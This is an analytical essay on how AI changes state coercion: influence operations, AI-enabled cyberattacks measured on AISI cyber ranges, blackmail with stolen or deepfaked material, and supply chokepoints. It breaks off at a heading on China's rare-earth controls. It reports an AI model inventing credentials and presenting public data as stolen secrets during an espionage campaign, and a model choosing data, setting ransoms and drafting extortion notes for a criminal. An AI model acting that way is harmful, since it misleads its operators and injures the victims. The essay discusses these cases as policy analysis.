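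Influence campaigns may also protect a source of leverage a state wants to use later. In 2022, a Chinese network attacked the Australian company Lynas over its plans for a rare-earths plant in Texas, and then two other companies that were planning production in North America. A campaign that delayed a rival supplier would make other countries depend on China for longer. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) compares the 2022 attacks to the two Chinese campaigns in the first row of the table. One blamed data centres for rising electricity bills, and the other criticised American tariffs and had links to accounts that falsely claimed ChatGPT users' data had leaked. OpenAI is an interested party, since it was one of the targets and needs data centres. It acknowledged that the concern about energy prices was genuine and found no sign that the campaigns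 had changed public opinion.

### What takedown reports miss

An AI company can see only what people do with its own models. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) reports that an operation Anthropic had exposed was run by an actor that OpenAI had separately caught the year before. Neither company would have detected the activity if the actor had run a downloaded model on its own computers, as the Chinese teams said they did. ChatGPT's refusal therefore denied the Takaichi campaign one tool but did not stop it, and OpenAI learned of the campaign only because the user returned to ChatGPT with documents about it.

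Leaked internal documents from the Chinese company GoLaxy give a rare view of influence work outside the American companies' reach. Axios' *Foreign disinformation enters AI-powered era* (2025) reports that the documents suggest GoLaxy was using generative AI to build influence operations in Taiwan and Hong Kong. In a podcast by Lawfare, an American site on law and national security, researchers described the company's "Smart Propaganda System", which collects millions of data points a day, builds psychological profiles and generates fake personas. The documents are better evidence of GoLaxy's aims than of its results, because a company may exaggerate its product even in internal papers.

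The published cases may also over-represent careless operators. Huo (2026), in *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns*, notes that Russian operatives used ChatGPT to update their bosses, which revealed campaigns that nobody had previously attributed to Russia. More disciplined operatives would leave less evidence. Companies also choose which of the cases they catch to publish. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) presents its cases as the most notable and novel, not as typical misuse. The published record therefore probably omits the least notable failures as well as the best-hidden successes.

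Iranian state propagandists have used Claude to draft the doctrine for their campaigns, but DiResta (2026) notes in *Production, Persuasion, and Power* that the effect on opinion is still an open question. According to EEAS, most large platforms restrict access to the data researchers need to measure how far a campaign spread. Even complete data would not show whether a minister had dropped a policy because of a campaign.

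## AI-enabled cyberattack as a threat

A cyberattack looks like a better basis for a threat than an influence campaign, because it can do harm, such as stopping a city's water pumps, whatever the residents believe. But cyber operations between rival states have rarely won concessions, partly because few came with a demand. AI is making cyberattacks cheaper and easier, but it gives a state leverage only if it increases the harm the target fears (H) or widens the gap between the risk of harm if the target refuses (p) and the risk if it complies (q).

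### What AI can break into

The AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government research body, measures this ability with cyber ranges, which are simulated computer networks that a model has to break into without human help. In April 2026 Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete The Last Ones, a range that simulates a 32-step attack on a small, weakly defended company. The hardest range AISI has built since, Zero Energy, took five months to build and follows many of the practices security experts recommend. Unlike earlier ranges, it has no weak point deliberately placed for the model to find.

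Two OpenAI models have now broken into the Zero Energy cyber range (AISI, *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy*, 2026). The median successful run cost $168 and took 15.4 hours for GPT-6.2 Astra, compared with $429 and 42.6 hours for GPT-6 Astra (Constantin, *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, 2026). AISI's chief executive wrote, "We expected this range to hold for a lot longer." The table adds results for a later version of Mythos Preview from *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts*.

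| Simulated network | Model | Successful runs |
|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones (small company, weak defences) | Claude Mythos Preview, first version | 3 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview, later version | 6 of 10 |
| Cooling Tower (industrial control system) | Claude Mythos Preview, later version | 3 of 10 |
| Zero Energy (hardened company network) | GPT-5.6 Sol | None |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6 Astra | All 11 that finished |
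| Zero Energy | GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 |

AISI had switched off the safeguards that normally stop the two models from helping with cyberattacks, and a set-up error gave the models more initial access than AISI intended. The results are therefore a better guide to what a government could do with its own unrestricted model than to what a member of the public could do with ChatGPT. Nobody was defending the network, so a run could succeed even if a real security team would have detected and removed the intruder.

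The models seem to have improved less at avoiding notice. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the AI security testing company Irregular, reports an average success rate of 100 percent for GPT-6 Astra on simulated network attacks, up from 94 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. On evasion, Astra scored 52 percent and Sol 51 percent. Irregular also saw no successful attacks on fully hardened targets. Success against a company's office network also does not show that a model could disrupt a power station. The test in the table closest to physical disruption is Cooling Tower, where the model failed more often than it succeeded.

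### AI in real intrusions

In November 2025 Anthropic reported that its own model had done most of the work in an espionage campaign against about 30 organisations, including large technology companies and government agencies. Anthropic judged that the group responsible was sponsored by the Chinese state. Irregular's *From AI-assisted to AI-orchestrated* calls this the first documented state-backed campaign with a leading AI model as a core operator.

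The model also invented usernames and passwords and presented public information as stolen secrets, according to the accountancy body ICAEW's summary. Spies can discard a false report with little harm. A government that issued an ultimatum because an AI agent had wrongly reported control of a rival's power grid would discover the error when the deadline passed and it could not carry out its threat. Newer models are more capable, but officials would still have to check an agent's claims before risking their reputation on them.

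The campaign came with no demand, so it is evidence of capability but not of coercion. An August 2026 case is closer to preparation for a threat. The National Security Agency, the FBI and other American agencies warned that unidentified hackers were using AI-generated scripts against a type of Siemens controller that runs pumps and other machinery at water, energy and farming sites. According to The Record's *NSA, FBI warns of hackers using AI-generated tools in attacks*, the agencies believed the hackers were studying these sites to disrupt them later. They also said AI had greatly reduced the time and expertise needed to write such tools.

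The head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) said in a 2026 speech that hostile states were behind 75 percent of cyberattacks on British infrastructure. The NCSC thinks attackers will probably use AI by 2028 to exploit known flaws in old technology on a large scale across essential services, according to RUSI's *Hostile States Behind 75% of Cyber Attacks on UK Infrastructure*.

### Volt Typhoon and hidden access

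Pre-positioning means gaining hidden access to a rival's systems in peacetime to be able to disrupt them later. American officials have warned for years about a Chinese-linked group they call Volt Typhoon, which has gained and kept access to American infrastructure. *Are hacks of U.S. water facilities a new front* (McLaughlin, 2026) describes their fear that the group would cause havoc in a conflict, for example if China invaded Taiwan. In late 2022 Microsoft detected the hack of a water system in Guam, an American island in the Pacific with large military bases. American intelligence agencies later concluded that China had organised it, according to *Water systems are ripe for cyberattacks, experts warn after suspected Iranian hacks* (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026).

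Volt Typhoon's secrecy suggests that China wants access to American infrastructure mainly for use in a war, since a state that only wanted to frighten its rival would have no reason to hide. But now that Americans know about the access, it works as an unspoken threat, because they can infer that defending Taiwan might mean water and power failures at home.

The implied demand is that the United States stay out, so this is deterrence, which avoids some of the usual problems with cyber threats. China does not have to set a deadline. It can also offer some assurance by leaving its access unused, because each year without disruption is evidence that it will not cause any as long as the United States does not intervene. China would lose both advantages if it demanded that the United States withdraw forces already in the region.

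The threat's deterrent effect is harder to judge. An American president willing to lose ships and crews over Taiwan would probably not be deterred by temporary blackouts, so the threat matters mostly if the president is already close to staying out. The access may be more valuable for obstructing American forces. Cutting water or power to bases and ports could delay them, and a delay of a few days might help an invasion succeed. AI could help an intruder keep many such footholds open as engineers replace and update equipment, but the flat evasion scores suggest that defenders would also have more footholds to find.

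### The attacks on American water systems

The closest case to an open cyber threat against a major power came in July 2026, during the war that the United States and Israel had begun against Iran in February. CSIS's *The Cyberattacks on the U.S Water Sector and the Iran Question* reports that hackers disrupted equipment at water systems in at least 12 states and 100 municipalities. In Braham, a Minnesota town of about 1,700 people, the treatment plant's pump stopped, and workers took manual control and restored the flow within a couple of hours. The head of the industrial security company Dragos told McLaughlin that he could not recall so many targets suffering practical effects at once.

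The attackers did not need advanced AI. They looked for devices exposed to the internet, some of which still had their factory passwords. CSIS reports that the CyberAv3ngers, a group believed to have links with Iran's Revolutionary Guards, claimed the attacks as a warning to the United States to back down and retaliation for attacks on Iran.

The attacks were weak as coercion in almost every respect. The harm was small and brief. The message, "Back down," did not specify what the United States should stop doing, and it may not have come from the Iranian government. CSIS points out that the war had damaged Iran's communications and split its leadership, so middle-ranking officers may have acted alone, perhaps to spoil negotiations. If they did, the leaders in Tehran could not reliably promise that the attacks would end. CSIS considers Iran's main source of leverage to be its ability to close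 the Strait of Hormuz, an oil route.

The target also declined to acknowledge the threat. American intelligence agencies blamed the Revolutionary Guards, but the government had not officially named a culprit by mid-August, and President Trump blamed Minnesota, which he called "grossly incompetent" (quoted in Schneier (2026), *Iran Cyberattacks Against Minnesota Water Systems*). CSIS suggests that he may have done this deliberately to keep talks with Iran going. Whenever the damage is small enough and its origin is uncertain, a leader can shift the blame in this way to avoid looking weak without yielding or retaliating, which would be much harder after a missile strike.

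### American operations in Venezuela and against Iran

On 3 January 2026 American forces captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, in a raid on Caracas. Trump said the city's lights had gone out "due to a certain expertise we have", and America's top general said Cyber Command had helped prepare the way. Former officials saw several signs of a cyber operation in the blackout, according to Axios' *Maduro raid had telltale signs of a cyber-enabled blackout* (2026). RUSI's *Layered Ambiguity* is more cautious, because American forces could also have used jamming and graphite bombs, which short-circuit power lines, and Venezuela's grid had been failing for years.

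The blackout, whatever its cause, supported an act of brute force, because the Americans took Maduro without needing him to agree. The pressure before the raid looks more like coercion. In December 2025 the United States seized an oil tanker, and a week later a cyberattack on Venezuela's state oil company reportedly halted deliveries. The company blamed Washington, though independent researchers have not confirmed this. If the company was right, the cyberattack was one of several kinds of US pressure that together were not enough to avoid the use of force.

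The main precedent against Iran dates from 2019. After Iran shot down an American drone, Trump called off an air strike and reportedly had Cyber Command attack Iranian intelligence instead. RUSI notes that observers saw this as measured retaliation. A cyberattack may be useful to a leader who wants to respond without killing anyone, but its mildness also limits what he can extract by threatening one.

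Governments rarely discuss their cyber operations, because rivals learn from what they disclose. Other governments learned from Trump's remark about Caracas that the United States might be able to black out a capital, but not how. That probably makes American threats more credible in general, but it does not show any particular government that its own grid is at risk.

### Obstacles that AI weakens

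Access to a rival's network does not last, since engineers replace machines and repair flaws. For example, an intruder that typically keeps its access to a power company for six months and then needs twelve months to get back in has access a third of the time, so it may be locked out when the deadline it has set arrives. If AI cuts the return time to one month, the intruder has access 86 percent of the time. If the company also uses AI and finds the intruder within a month, the figure falls to 50 percent. This share is the average stay divided by the sum of the average stay and the average return time, so it rises only if AI shortens the return time by a larger proportion than the stay.

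Poorly defended systems hardly present this obstacle. CSIS says that Iranian hackers had held some of their access since January 2025, about 18 months before the July attacks. The machines that open valves and dose chemicals are often decades old, and McLaughlin's sources say that some flaws have no fix. Cheap AI mainly lets an attacker keep access to more of these targets at once. At 168 dollars an attempt, trying 1,000 networks would cost 168,000 dollars. Even if only one attempt in a hundred worked, each success would cost 16,800 dollars, which is trivial for a state.

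Zero Energy is less informative about whether models could get back into a well-defended network. The models succeeded repeatedly against the same network, whereas a real company would close the route they used after the first intrusion. However, the models also found routes that AISI had not put there, which suggests that closing one would not always keep them out.

A threat may also reveal the method behind it. AI probably makes the most difference here, because it can make methods easier to replace. A state that can find a new way in for a few hundred dollars loses little by revealing one. But it still loses the foothold it has demonstrated, which may have taken months to place in an important system.

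Access to many targets partly answers another standard objection, that nobody can predict what a cyberattack will do. If a state has access to ten water systems and each attack has an even chance of working, at least three will succeed about 95 percent of the time, provided that the outcomes are independent. They would not be independent if a single update could close the same flaw in every system. So a coercer could credibly threaten to cause some disruption somewhere, but not to shut down a particular plant on a particular day.

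Launching many attacks does not help a state control how much harm each one does. RUSI judges that cyber operations are much harder to scale and calibrate than bombing. They can do too little, as in Braham, and repeating them would not necessarily help, because a hacker cannot reach a pump that workers have disconnected and are running by hand. They can also do too much. During Venezuela's major blackout in 2019, which most experts attribute to decayed power lines, hospitals struggled to keep equipment running and 26 people reportedly died. A state that meant to cause a one-hour power cut in such a grid might kill people and start a war. AI may be able to map a rival's computers thoroughly, but the map will not show how an ageing grid will fail.

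### Obstacles that remain

Public tests such as AISI's have made it easier to believe that a state with a leading model could break into a hardened network. They have also made bluffing easier, because many states can now plausibly claim to be inside a rival's power grid, where before only a few could. The target still has to judge whether the state making the threat has actually broken in. That state can prove it by revealing something only an intruder could know, or by stopping a machine at a time it has announced, but either would help the defenders find the intrusion.

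**Attribution.** A coercer can always say who it is, but it must be believed and then survive the retaliation. Investigators identify hackers partly by their habits, as CSIS explains, and an AI agent could imitate another group's habits on instruction. This would help a state that wants to hide or frame someone else, but it would hurt a coercer whose target suspects that a third party is making the threat. Announcing an attack beforehand partly solves this problem. In March 2026 Handala, a group that experts link to Iran, threatened the FBI and then hacked its director (The National, 2026), which left little doubt about who had done it. Responsibility for the July attacks was less clear. McLaughlin reported on 12 August that nobody had taken credit, whereas CSIS describes a claim by the CyberAv3ngers.

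**Assurance.** AI does not help a target check that the intruder has gone. A coercer could hand over a list of its footholds and the flaws it used, but the target could not tell whether the list was complete. Easy access also tends to raise q along with p, because even an intruder that has left can easily return.

Assurance also suffers when many others can attack. Let r be the chance that somebody else will cause the same harm whatever the target does. If the harm can happen only once, the target's risk is 1 − (1 − r) × (1 − p) after refusing and 1 − (1 − r) × (1 − q) after complying. The difference, which determines the coercer's leverage, is

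(1 − r) × (p − q)

Suppose p is 0.5, q is 0.2 and the harm is 100. With no other attackers, complying is worth up to 30 to the target. If r is 0.4, complying is worth only up to 18, so a target that would lose 25 by giving in would refuse. The formula overstates this effect when separate attacks add to one another's damage, because the target then still gains from stopping one of them. But if almost anyone can break into a system, giving in to one attacker does little to protect it.

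### Who gains

Large powers get the best models first, but others soon follow. The Decoder reports that AISI found open-weight models, which anyone can download and run without supervision, were about four months behind the leading closed models on narrow hacking tasks and about seven months behind on simulated networks. These estimates may not hold for the most recent jumps in ability. A seven-month lag gives much more protection to a company that patches its systems every week than to a water plant that has run the same controller for twenty years.

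AI has increased the ability of weaker attackers to do harm the most. According to the law firm Mishcon de Reya, Anthropic's data on misuse of its models suggest that AI has let unsophisticated attackers work at the technical level of much more capable ones. The NCSC also expected AI to give more states and private groups the means to break into systems, and to widen the divide between organisations that keep up with the threat and the large number that do not.

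A small state cannot easily turn its ability to hurt a large one into leverage. It must identify itself to make a demand, and the large power can then retaliate by many other means. CSIS thought an American cyber response to the July attacks highly likely, even though Trump had publicly dismissed Iran's role. Iran could reach pumps in Minnesota, but its threat to shipping in the Gulf is easier to attribute, lasts as long as Iran wants, and ends visibly when Iran stops. A small state may do better at deterrence, by warning a stronger one that an attack will bring disruption to the stronger state's own territory.

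Large powers gain less from AI-enabled cyberattack, which gives them one more form of pressure alongside sanctions and military force. They can survive being identified as the attacker, and a government with firm control over its hackers can at least promise to call them off. The best example is China's apparent preparations for a war over Taiwan, where the cyber threat supports a much larger military one.

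The most exposed countries may be middle powers with highly connected economies but no leading AI developer of their own. Chatham House's *In the face of growing AI cyber threats* (2026) describes middle powers as anxious about their cybersecurity and argues, from earlier cyber crises, that they are stronger working together. A large power could threaten one of them with disruption at little risk to itself. The target's decision to give in would still depend on whether it expected the intruder to leave its networks afterwards.

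## Blackmail with stolen or fabricated material

An intruder in a rival's computer network can copy files as well as shut down machines, and threatening to release the files may be more effective. Engineers who lock the intruder out still cannot retrieve what it copied. A blackmailer can also prove that it holds the files by publishing a few and keeping the rest, whereas a state that demonstrates a cyberattack may lose the access it needs to attack again. Blackmail with stolen files therefore tends to have a high p, the chance that harm follows a refusal.

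A state can threaten to release another government's secrets unless that government changes a policy. It can also threaten an individual official whose decision it wants to influence. The official may yield to a threat that the government as a whole would ignore, because the scandal would fall on the official alone, while others would bear most of the harm from giving in. A minister who signs away a disputed island, for example, loses little personally if nobody learns why. But officials seldom decide alone, and one who reports the approach can let colleagues take over the decision.

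### Copies and repeat demands

Assurance remains the weak point of blackmail. A blackmailer that keeps a copy would gain little by publishing it after the target complied, since that would end its hold over the target. It is more likely to come back with a new demand. Let s be the chance that it does so after each concession. A target that always gives in pays C once, again with probability s, and so on:

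C + sC + s²C + … = C / (1 − s)

If the blackmailer publishes nothing while the target keeps conceding, yielding makes sense only when this total is less than p × H. If C is 10, H is 100 and p is 0.3, refusing brings an average loss of 30. When s is 0.5, the concessions add up to 20 and the target yields. When s is 0.8, they add up to 50 and the target refuses. For an official, s may be especially high, because after the first concession the blackmailer can also threaten to reveal that the official betrayed the country under pressure.

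Criminal cases support the suspicion that blackmailers keep copies. When British investigators took over the systems of the ransomware group LockBit in February 2024, they found data belonging to victims who had already paid, The Record reported. LockBit did not routinely delete stolen data after payment, according to the National Crime Agency's *LockBit leader unmasked and sanctioned*. Even the criminals who carried out attacks with LockBit's software did not know this, according to *Did LockBit really delete your data if you paid them?* (2024). A gang that lives on ransoms has reason to protect its reputation, but victims can see only whether it publishes their files and cannot check that it has deleted them.

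In December 2024 hackers stole the data of millions of students and teachers from PowerSchool, an American company whose software holds school records. PowerSchool paid them. It knew that they might keep the data despite their evidence of deletion, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *PowerSchool Admits Ransom Payment Amid Fresh Extortion Demands*. By May 2025 criminals were trying to extort the school districts themselves (Langreo and Prothero, 2025).

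### The Sony case

The best-documented case of a government linking a state to a demand accompanied by leaks did not involve AI. On 24 November 2014, employees of the film studio Sony Pictures received a message from hackers calling themselves the Guardians of Peace. The group had taken as much as 100 terabytes of data and put five Sony films on file-sharing sites, according to EBSCO's *Sony Pictures Entertainment data breach 2014*. On 8 December, a self-described member released more documents and demanded that Sony halt *The Interview*, a comedy about a plot to kill North Korea's leader (Huddleston, 2014).

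Sony did not give in to the leaks. On 16 December a note apparently from the hackers threatened cinemas showing the film and told readers to remember 11 September 2001, according to Fortune's *Sony hackers threaten attacks on The Interview theaters* (2014). Several large cinema chains pulled out, and Sony cancelled the release the next day (Fitzpatrick, 2014). The order of events suggests that the threat of violence, and the cinemas' reaction to it, influenced Sony more than the stolen files did. By then the hackers had published thousands of employees' emails and personal data, so Sony had less left to protect.

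The hackers then asked for more. They called Sony "very wise" and said that its data was safe "as long as you make no more trouble" (Coyle, 2014). The Washington Times (2014) reported that they also demanded that the trailers be taken off every website and that the film not be released or leaked in any form, including piracy. Sony could not stop strangers from pirating the film, so it could not be sure of meeting these terms. About a week after the cancellation, Sony released the film online and in some independent cinemas.

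The American government formally accused North Korea on 19 December. The case shows that a state-linked group can make a foreign company yield for a few days. It is weak evidence that governments would yield, because they do not depend on cinema chains and can retaliate.

### Sorting files and writing demands

A state that steals a huge archive has to find the few documents it could use to blackmail someone. At 30 seconds per email, a person would need more than 8,000 hours, or about four years of full-time work, to check a million emails. AI agents can split the job among many copies of a model. They can also look for patterns that a reader might miss, such as payments that coincide with an official's decisions.

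Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (2025) describes a criminal who used Claude Code, the company's programming agent, to attack at least 17 organisations in about a month, including government bodies, hospitals and emergency services. The criminal threatened to publish the victims' files rather than locking them. Claude helped break into the networks, chose which data to take, and studied the victims' finances to set ransoms of $75,000 to $500,000. It then wrote notes with deadlines of 48 to 72 hours and threats based on the regulations each victim faced. It also drew up "profit plans" with alternatives, such as selling the data or blackmailing the individuals named in it.

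To illustrate the method, Anthropic published a simulated ransom note to a defence contractor. The note lists whom the blackmailer would tell, including export-control agencies, competitors and newspapers, and presents the ransom as a fraction of what the victim stood to lose. In terms of the yielding rule, the AI estimated H and set C well below it. The note also offers to verify deletion, which no blackmailer can really do.

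The case shows that one person can run many tailored threats at once, but Anthropic does not report how many victims paid, so it does not show that tailoring makes victims yield. Blackmail is also better suited to extracting money than to changing policy. A blackmailer can reduce a ransom until the victim prefers to pay, but a state that wants a rival to leave an alliance cannot scale down its demand in the same way. AI can also discredit a blackmailer by making false claims. In the 2025 espionage campaign, the model presented public information as stolen secrets. An official threatened over an affair that the AI had invented would know at once that the blackmailer had no evidence.

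### Fabricated images of officials

A blackmailer who has no damaging material can now fabricate it. In March and April 2024, more than 70 people in Singapore received extortion letters with photographs manipulated to show them in lewd poses. According to Bernama's *Singapore FM, Several MPs Receive Letters With Fake Distasteful Images, Threats*, the foreign minister and several members of parliament were among those targeted. They made the threats public and went to the police.

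In a larger wave that November, more than 100 recipients in over 30 government agencies reported emails demanding 50,000 dollars' worth of cryptocurrency, according to Singapore's Ministry of Digital Development and Information (2024). Every email contained the same supposed screenshot from a compromising video, with only the face changed, and the faces seemed to come from public sources such as LinkedIn. Members of Hong Kong's legislature had received similar emails a few days earlier. By 28 November nobody in Singapore had reported losing money.

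The Express Tribune (2024) reported that some experts thought the senders of the blackmail emails might have wanted to destabilise Singapore before an election, but the senders asked only for money. The Jerusalem Post's *AI-powered sextortion scam targets high-profile Israelis and Americans* describes another scheme, which uses manipulated video calls, as a fraud. There is no publicly confirmed case of a state using AI-sorted or AI-fabricated material to demand a concession from another government or one of its officials, though a successful attempt would probably stay secret.

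Fabrication makes the assurance problem worse. Unlike deleting a stolen file, deleting a fake gives up little, because the blackmailer or anyone else can make another in minutes. In *Who Gets Deepfaked?*, Shultz (2026) audited 5,872 sitting members of national parliaments in the European Union and found 138 women (one in fourteen) and 9 men (one in five hundred) who were depicted in deepfake pornography or associated with it. More than a month after the authorities seized one large site, Google still returned 47 results from it. As with easy cyberattacks, giving in to one blackmailer would leave these politicians exposed to all the others.

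In *Deepfakes as a Democratic Threat*, Dan (2025) showed 2,085 people fabricated scandals about an innocent politician involving sex, corruption or prejudice. Fake videos damaged the politician's reputation, whether the technique was crude or advanced, but text-only fakes did not. A journalistic fact-check greatly reduced the damage and in some cases removed it.

*Deepfake videos degrade political reputations even when viewers realize they are fake* (Petrova, 2026) describes a study in which Michael Hameleers and colleagues showed more than 3,000 Americans and Dutch people either a genuine speech or a deepfake of a politician making extreme statements. Most viewers doubted the fakes but still thought less of the politician. A fact-check lowered belief in the video without repairing the reputation. The fact-checks may have achieved less because viewers already disbelieved the videos. The damage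 had largely faded within a week, so a blackmailer's fake is most threatening in the last days before a vote.

### When true material is easier to deny

The spread of fakes also helps people incriminated by genuine evidence, because they can dismiss it as fake. The legal scholars Bobby Chesney and Danielle Citron called this benefit the liar's dividend. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) treats it as a problem of inference. If 95 of every 100 damaging recordings in circulation are genuine and viewers cannot tell which, a denial has a 5 percent chance of being true. If the number of fakes then grows from 5 to 95, the chance rises to 50 percent, even though the genuine recordings have not changed.

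*The Liar's Dividend* (Schiff, Schiff and Bueno, 2024) used five experiments with 15,287 Americans, run between February 2021 and November 2022, to test whether such denials work. Participants learned about real offensive remarks by one of four former politicians, two from each party. Some read a transcript and, in two of the experiments, others watched the video. In four experiments the politician then either said nothing or falsely called the story misinformation, stressing that nobody can tell what is true any more or accusing political opponents of a smear. Participants then said whether they would support, defend, vote for and donate to the politician.

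When people read about the politician's remarks, a response stressing uncertainty raised support for the politician by 0.17 standard deviations on average, and one blaming opponents raised it by 0.21. In the first experiment, 44 percent of those who read about the remarks and saw no response opposed the politician, compared with 32 to 34 percent of those who read a denial. Even supporters of the other party became less hostile. When people watched video of the remarks, only one of four tests found a gain. That gain was 0.14 standard deviations, and it occurred when the politician blamed opponents shortly after the 2022 elections.

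AI may account for less of these gains than the term suggests. In the remaining experiment, claiming misinformation worked better than apologizing but not significantly better than a plain denial, which politicians have always been able to make. In another, a fact-check removed the gain, though it was small to begin with.

Later evidence on video is less favourable to a blackmailer. In *Deepfake! A Liar's Dividend for Audiovisual Material*, Grohmann, Halle and Appel (2026) showed 182 people in Germany real footage of American politicians slurring their words, supposedly drunk. When the politician called the video a deepfake, participants rated his or her leadership at 4.4 or 4.1 out of 7, depending on the politician, compared with about 3.0 after an apology. Comparing the lie with an apology makes it look more effective, because an apology confirms the scandal, whereas Schiff and colleagues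 had compared denials of video with silence. Only about a sixth of the gain came from participants thinking the video was fake. The sample was small and mostly students, but they had not seen the videos before, which may be closer to how people would encounter leaked footage.

| Material | Does a false denial help? | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Written report of what someone said | Yes | Consistent gains over silence in Schiff and colleagues |
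| Video | Sometimes | One gain in four tests against silence; a clear gain over apologising in Grohmann and colleagues |
| Sound recording without video | Unknown | Neither study tested it |
| Financial records | Unknown, but probably not if a bank or tax office holds a matching copy | Neither study tested them |

Who releases the material also matters. *Perceived and Actual AI Deepfakes* (2026) examined comments on a fake recording about a Sudanese general. Of these, 37 percent expressed distrust of the source and 15 percent expressed support for the person in the recording, but only 10 percent mentioned AI. Most people were judging the recording by their loyalties rather than by technical signs of forgery. People are especially likely to distrust a hostile government, so an official whom it exposes may find it easy to rally supporters.

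A denial can also be useful without convincing many people. *Synthetic Doubt and the Integrity of Digital Proof* (2026) argues that a commander on trial at the International Criminal Court could gain a procedural advantage by suggesting that a genuine recording is a clone. Similarly, an official facing exposure before a vote may need only enough doubt to delay an inquiry until the vote is over.

### Which kinds of blackmail gain

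AI probably strengthens blackmail most when the material is true and others can check it. Bank transfers, contracts and company registrations leave matching records elsewhere, so others may soon be able to disprove a denial. AI makes such records much easier to find in a stolen archive. A blackmailer who has them has good reason not to add forgeries, because if one were exposed, the target would have grounds to dismiss the rest.

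Some secrets can hurt a state even if the public never believes them. A leaked list of a country's informants puts them in danger if even one hostile intelligence service takes it seriously, and that service can investigate the names. Instead of giving in or accepting the harm, the government can bring its informants home and change its codes, on the assumption that the blackmailer will keep the list. These steps have drawbacks, but they permanently reduce the harm a leak could do, which no promise from the blackmailer could.

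Blackmail becomes less effective as fakes multiply if it relies on genuine material that outsiders cannot verify, such as an unsigned email or an account of a private conversation. A targeted official may stay afraid after the public has stopped believing such material, because the official knows it is true and may worry that a colleague or spouse will confirm it.

AI increases the volume of fabricated material but does little to make it a better means of changing policy. Suppose a fake would do 40 units of harm, and the target thinks it has a 0.5 chance of appearing if they refuse and a 0.45 chance if they comply, since anyone could make another. Complying is then worth at most 0.05 × 40 = 2 units, which would rarely be enough to change a vote, let alone secure a treaty. A blackmailer who wants money can send thousands of such threats and profit if one recipient pays, but a state needs a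 particular official to yield, and that official can publish the threat first, as Singapore's politicians did.

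## Cutting off access to AI, chips and minerals

A supplier can show that it has relented by resuming deliveries, whereas a blackmailer cannot prove that it has destroyed its last copy of a stolen file. President Truman relied on this in 1945, when he told France that the French army would get no more American supplies until it left the Aosta Valley. Only a few companies supply the most capable AI models, the chips that run them and the refined minerals the industry needs, and the governments that control those companies can make a similar threat.

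### What makes a chokepoint

A chokepoint is a supplier or input that others cannot quickly replace. *Weaponised interdependence* (Farrell and Newman, 2019) traces many chokepoints to ordinary business decisions. Banks and companies tend to join the network that already has the most members, so traffic concentrates in a few hubs, mostly in rich countries and especially in the United States. SWIFT, a cooperative near Brussels that carries payment instructions between banks, served about 500 firms in 1977 and some 11,000 by 2016. Its founders wanted a better system than telegrams and telex, but its success gave governments a way to shut a country's banks out of international payments.

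A government with authority over a network hub can read the information passing through it, which Farrell and Newman call the panopticon effect, or shut others out, which they call the chokepoint effect. Drezner (2020), in *The Uses and Abuses of Weaponized Interdependence*, defines weaponized interdependence as a condition in which a state can use its position in a network to gain a bargaining advantage.

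Cutting off access works only if there are very few hubs, because a buyer with many suppliers can switch to another. The government also needs legal or physical control of the hub and domestic laws that let it order a cut-off. If several states share control, they have to act together. Farrell and Newman argue that the United States could collect a great deal of information from the internet but lacked the institutions to cut other states off from it.

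The target must also be slow to find a substitute. Before the First World War, Britain dominated the world's undersea telegraph cables, and Germany responded by developing wireless. In terms of the rule for when a target yields, the harm from a cut-off is roughly the loss per month, L, multiplied by the number of months needed to replace what is missing, T. With H equal to L × T, the target does better to yield when

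C < (p − q) × L × T

AI depends on several inputs, and T differs greatly between them.

| Input | Who could withhold it | When a cut-off would hurt | How users could replace it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machines that print circuits on chips | The Netherlands, home of the leading maker, ASML | Gradually, as installed machines need servicing | With great difficulty, for the most advanced machines |
| Advanced chips | The United States, home of Nvidia | Gradually, because delivered chips keep working | Partly, with chips from firms such as Huawei |
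| Refined rare earths | China | When stocks run out | Over years, by building refineries elsewhere |
| Cloud computing | The United States, home of the largest providers | At once | Over months or longer, by moving data and software |
| The most capable models | The United States | At once | Often quickly, with a somewhat weaker model |

Rare earths are a group of metals used in magnets and electronics. China has about 90 percent of the world's refining capacity for them, according to Just Security's *Combatting AI Coercion and the Unexpected Climate Dividend*.

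The United States sanctioned the International Criminal Court's prosecutor, Karim Khan, over the court's arrest warrant for Israel's prime minister, and Khan reportedly soon lost access to his email, which Microsoft hosted. Microsoft told the British Parliament that the court had decided to disconnect him. According to *The Kill Switch and the Long Arm* (Chavez, 2026), Microsoft later corrected this testimony, after reports that it had warned the court to cut Khan off or lose the service entirely.

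### American chip controls

The first Trump administration restricted exports to keep China several generations behind in chip making, and President Biden continued the policy, according to CERRE's *Transatlantic cooperation on AI and national security* (2026). The United States had not made the controls conditional on anything China did, so China could not end them by complying. Withholding something just so that a rival will not have it is simple denial, which is closer to Schelling's brute force than to coercion.

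In 2025 the Trump administration relaxed the controls on Nvidia's chips. *Washington Could Defuse Europe’s “Kill Switch” Fears* (Reiners, 2026) explains the change by officials' fear that squeezing China's supply would hand the Chinese market to Huawei, not by any concession from China. The prospect of Chinese substitutes therefore weakened the policy, even though its aim was to deny China the chips and not to gain leverage.

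The United States pressed the Netherlands to stop ASML from selling its high-end chipmaking machines to China, despite the company's objections. It needed Dutch cooperation because it could not control this chokepoint alone. The European Union was cautious about Pax Silica, an American initiative to build an AI supply chain among allies. Reiners reports that France dropped its objections to the EU joining only after informal guarantees that Europe would not have to copy American chip controls.

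Tightening the controls further could make China less dependent. CEPA's *From Washington to Veldhoven* describes a discussion in which some participants warned that ending the servicing of ASML machines already in China could leave Chinese engineers free to take them apart and copy them. They also worried about retaliation, since the United States relies on Chinese medicines, chemicals and machine tools.

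Denial can conflict with coercion because a government that never wants its rival to have advanced chips cannot offer them as a reward for compliance. Offering them shows that it would accept the rival having them, and the rival may then doubt that the controls will last.

### China's rare-earth controls

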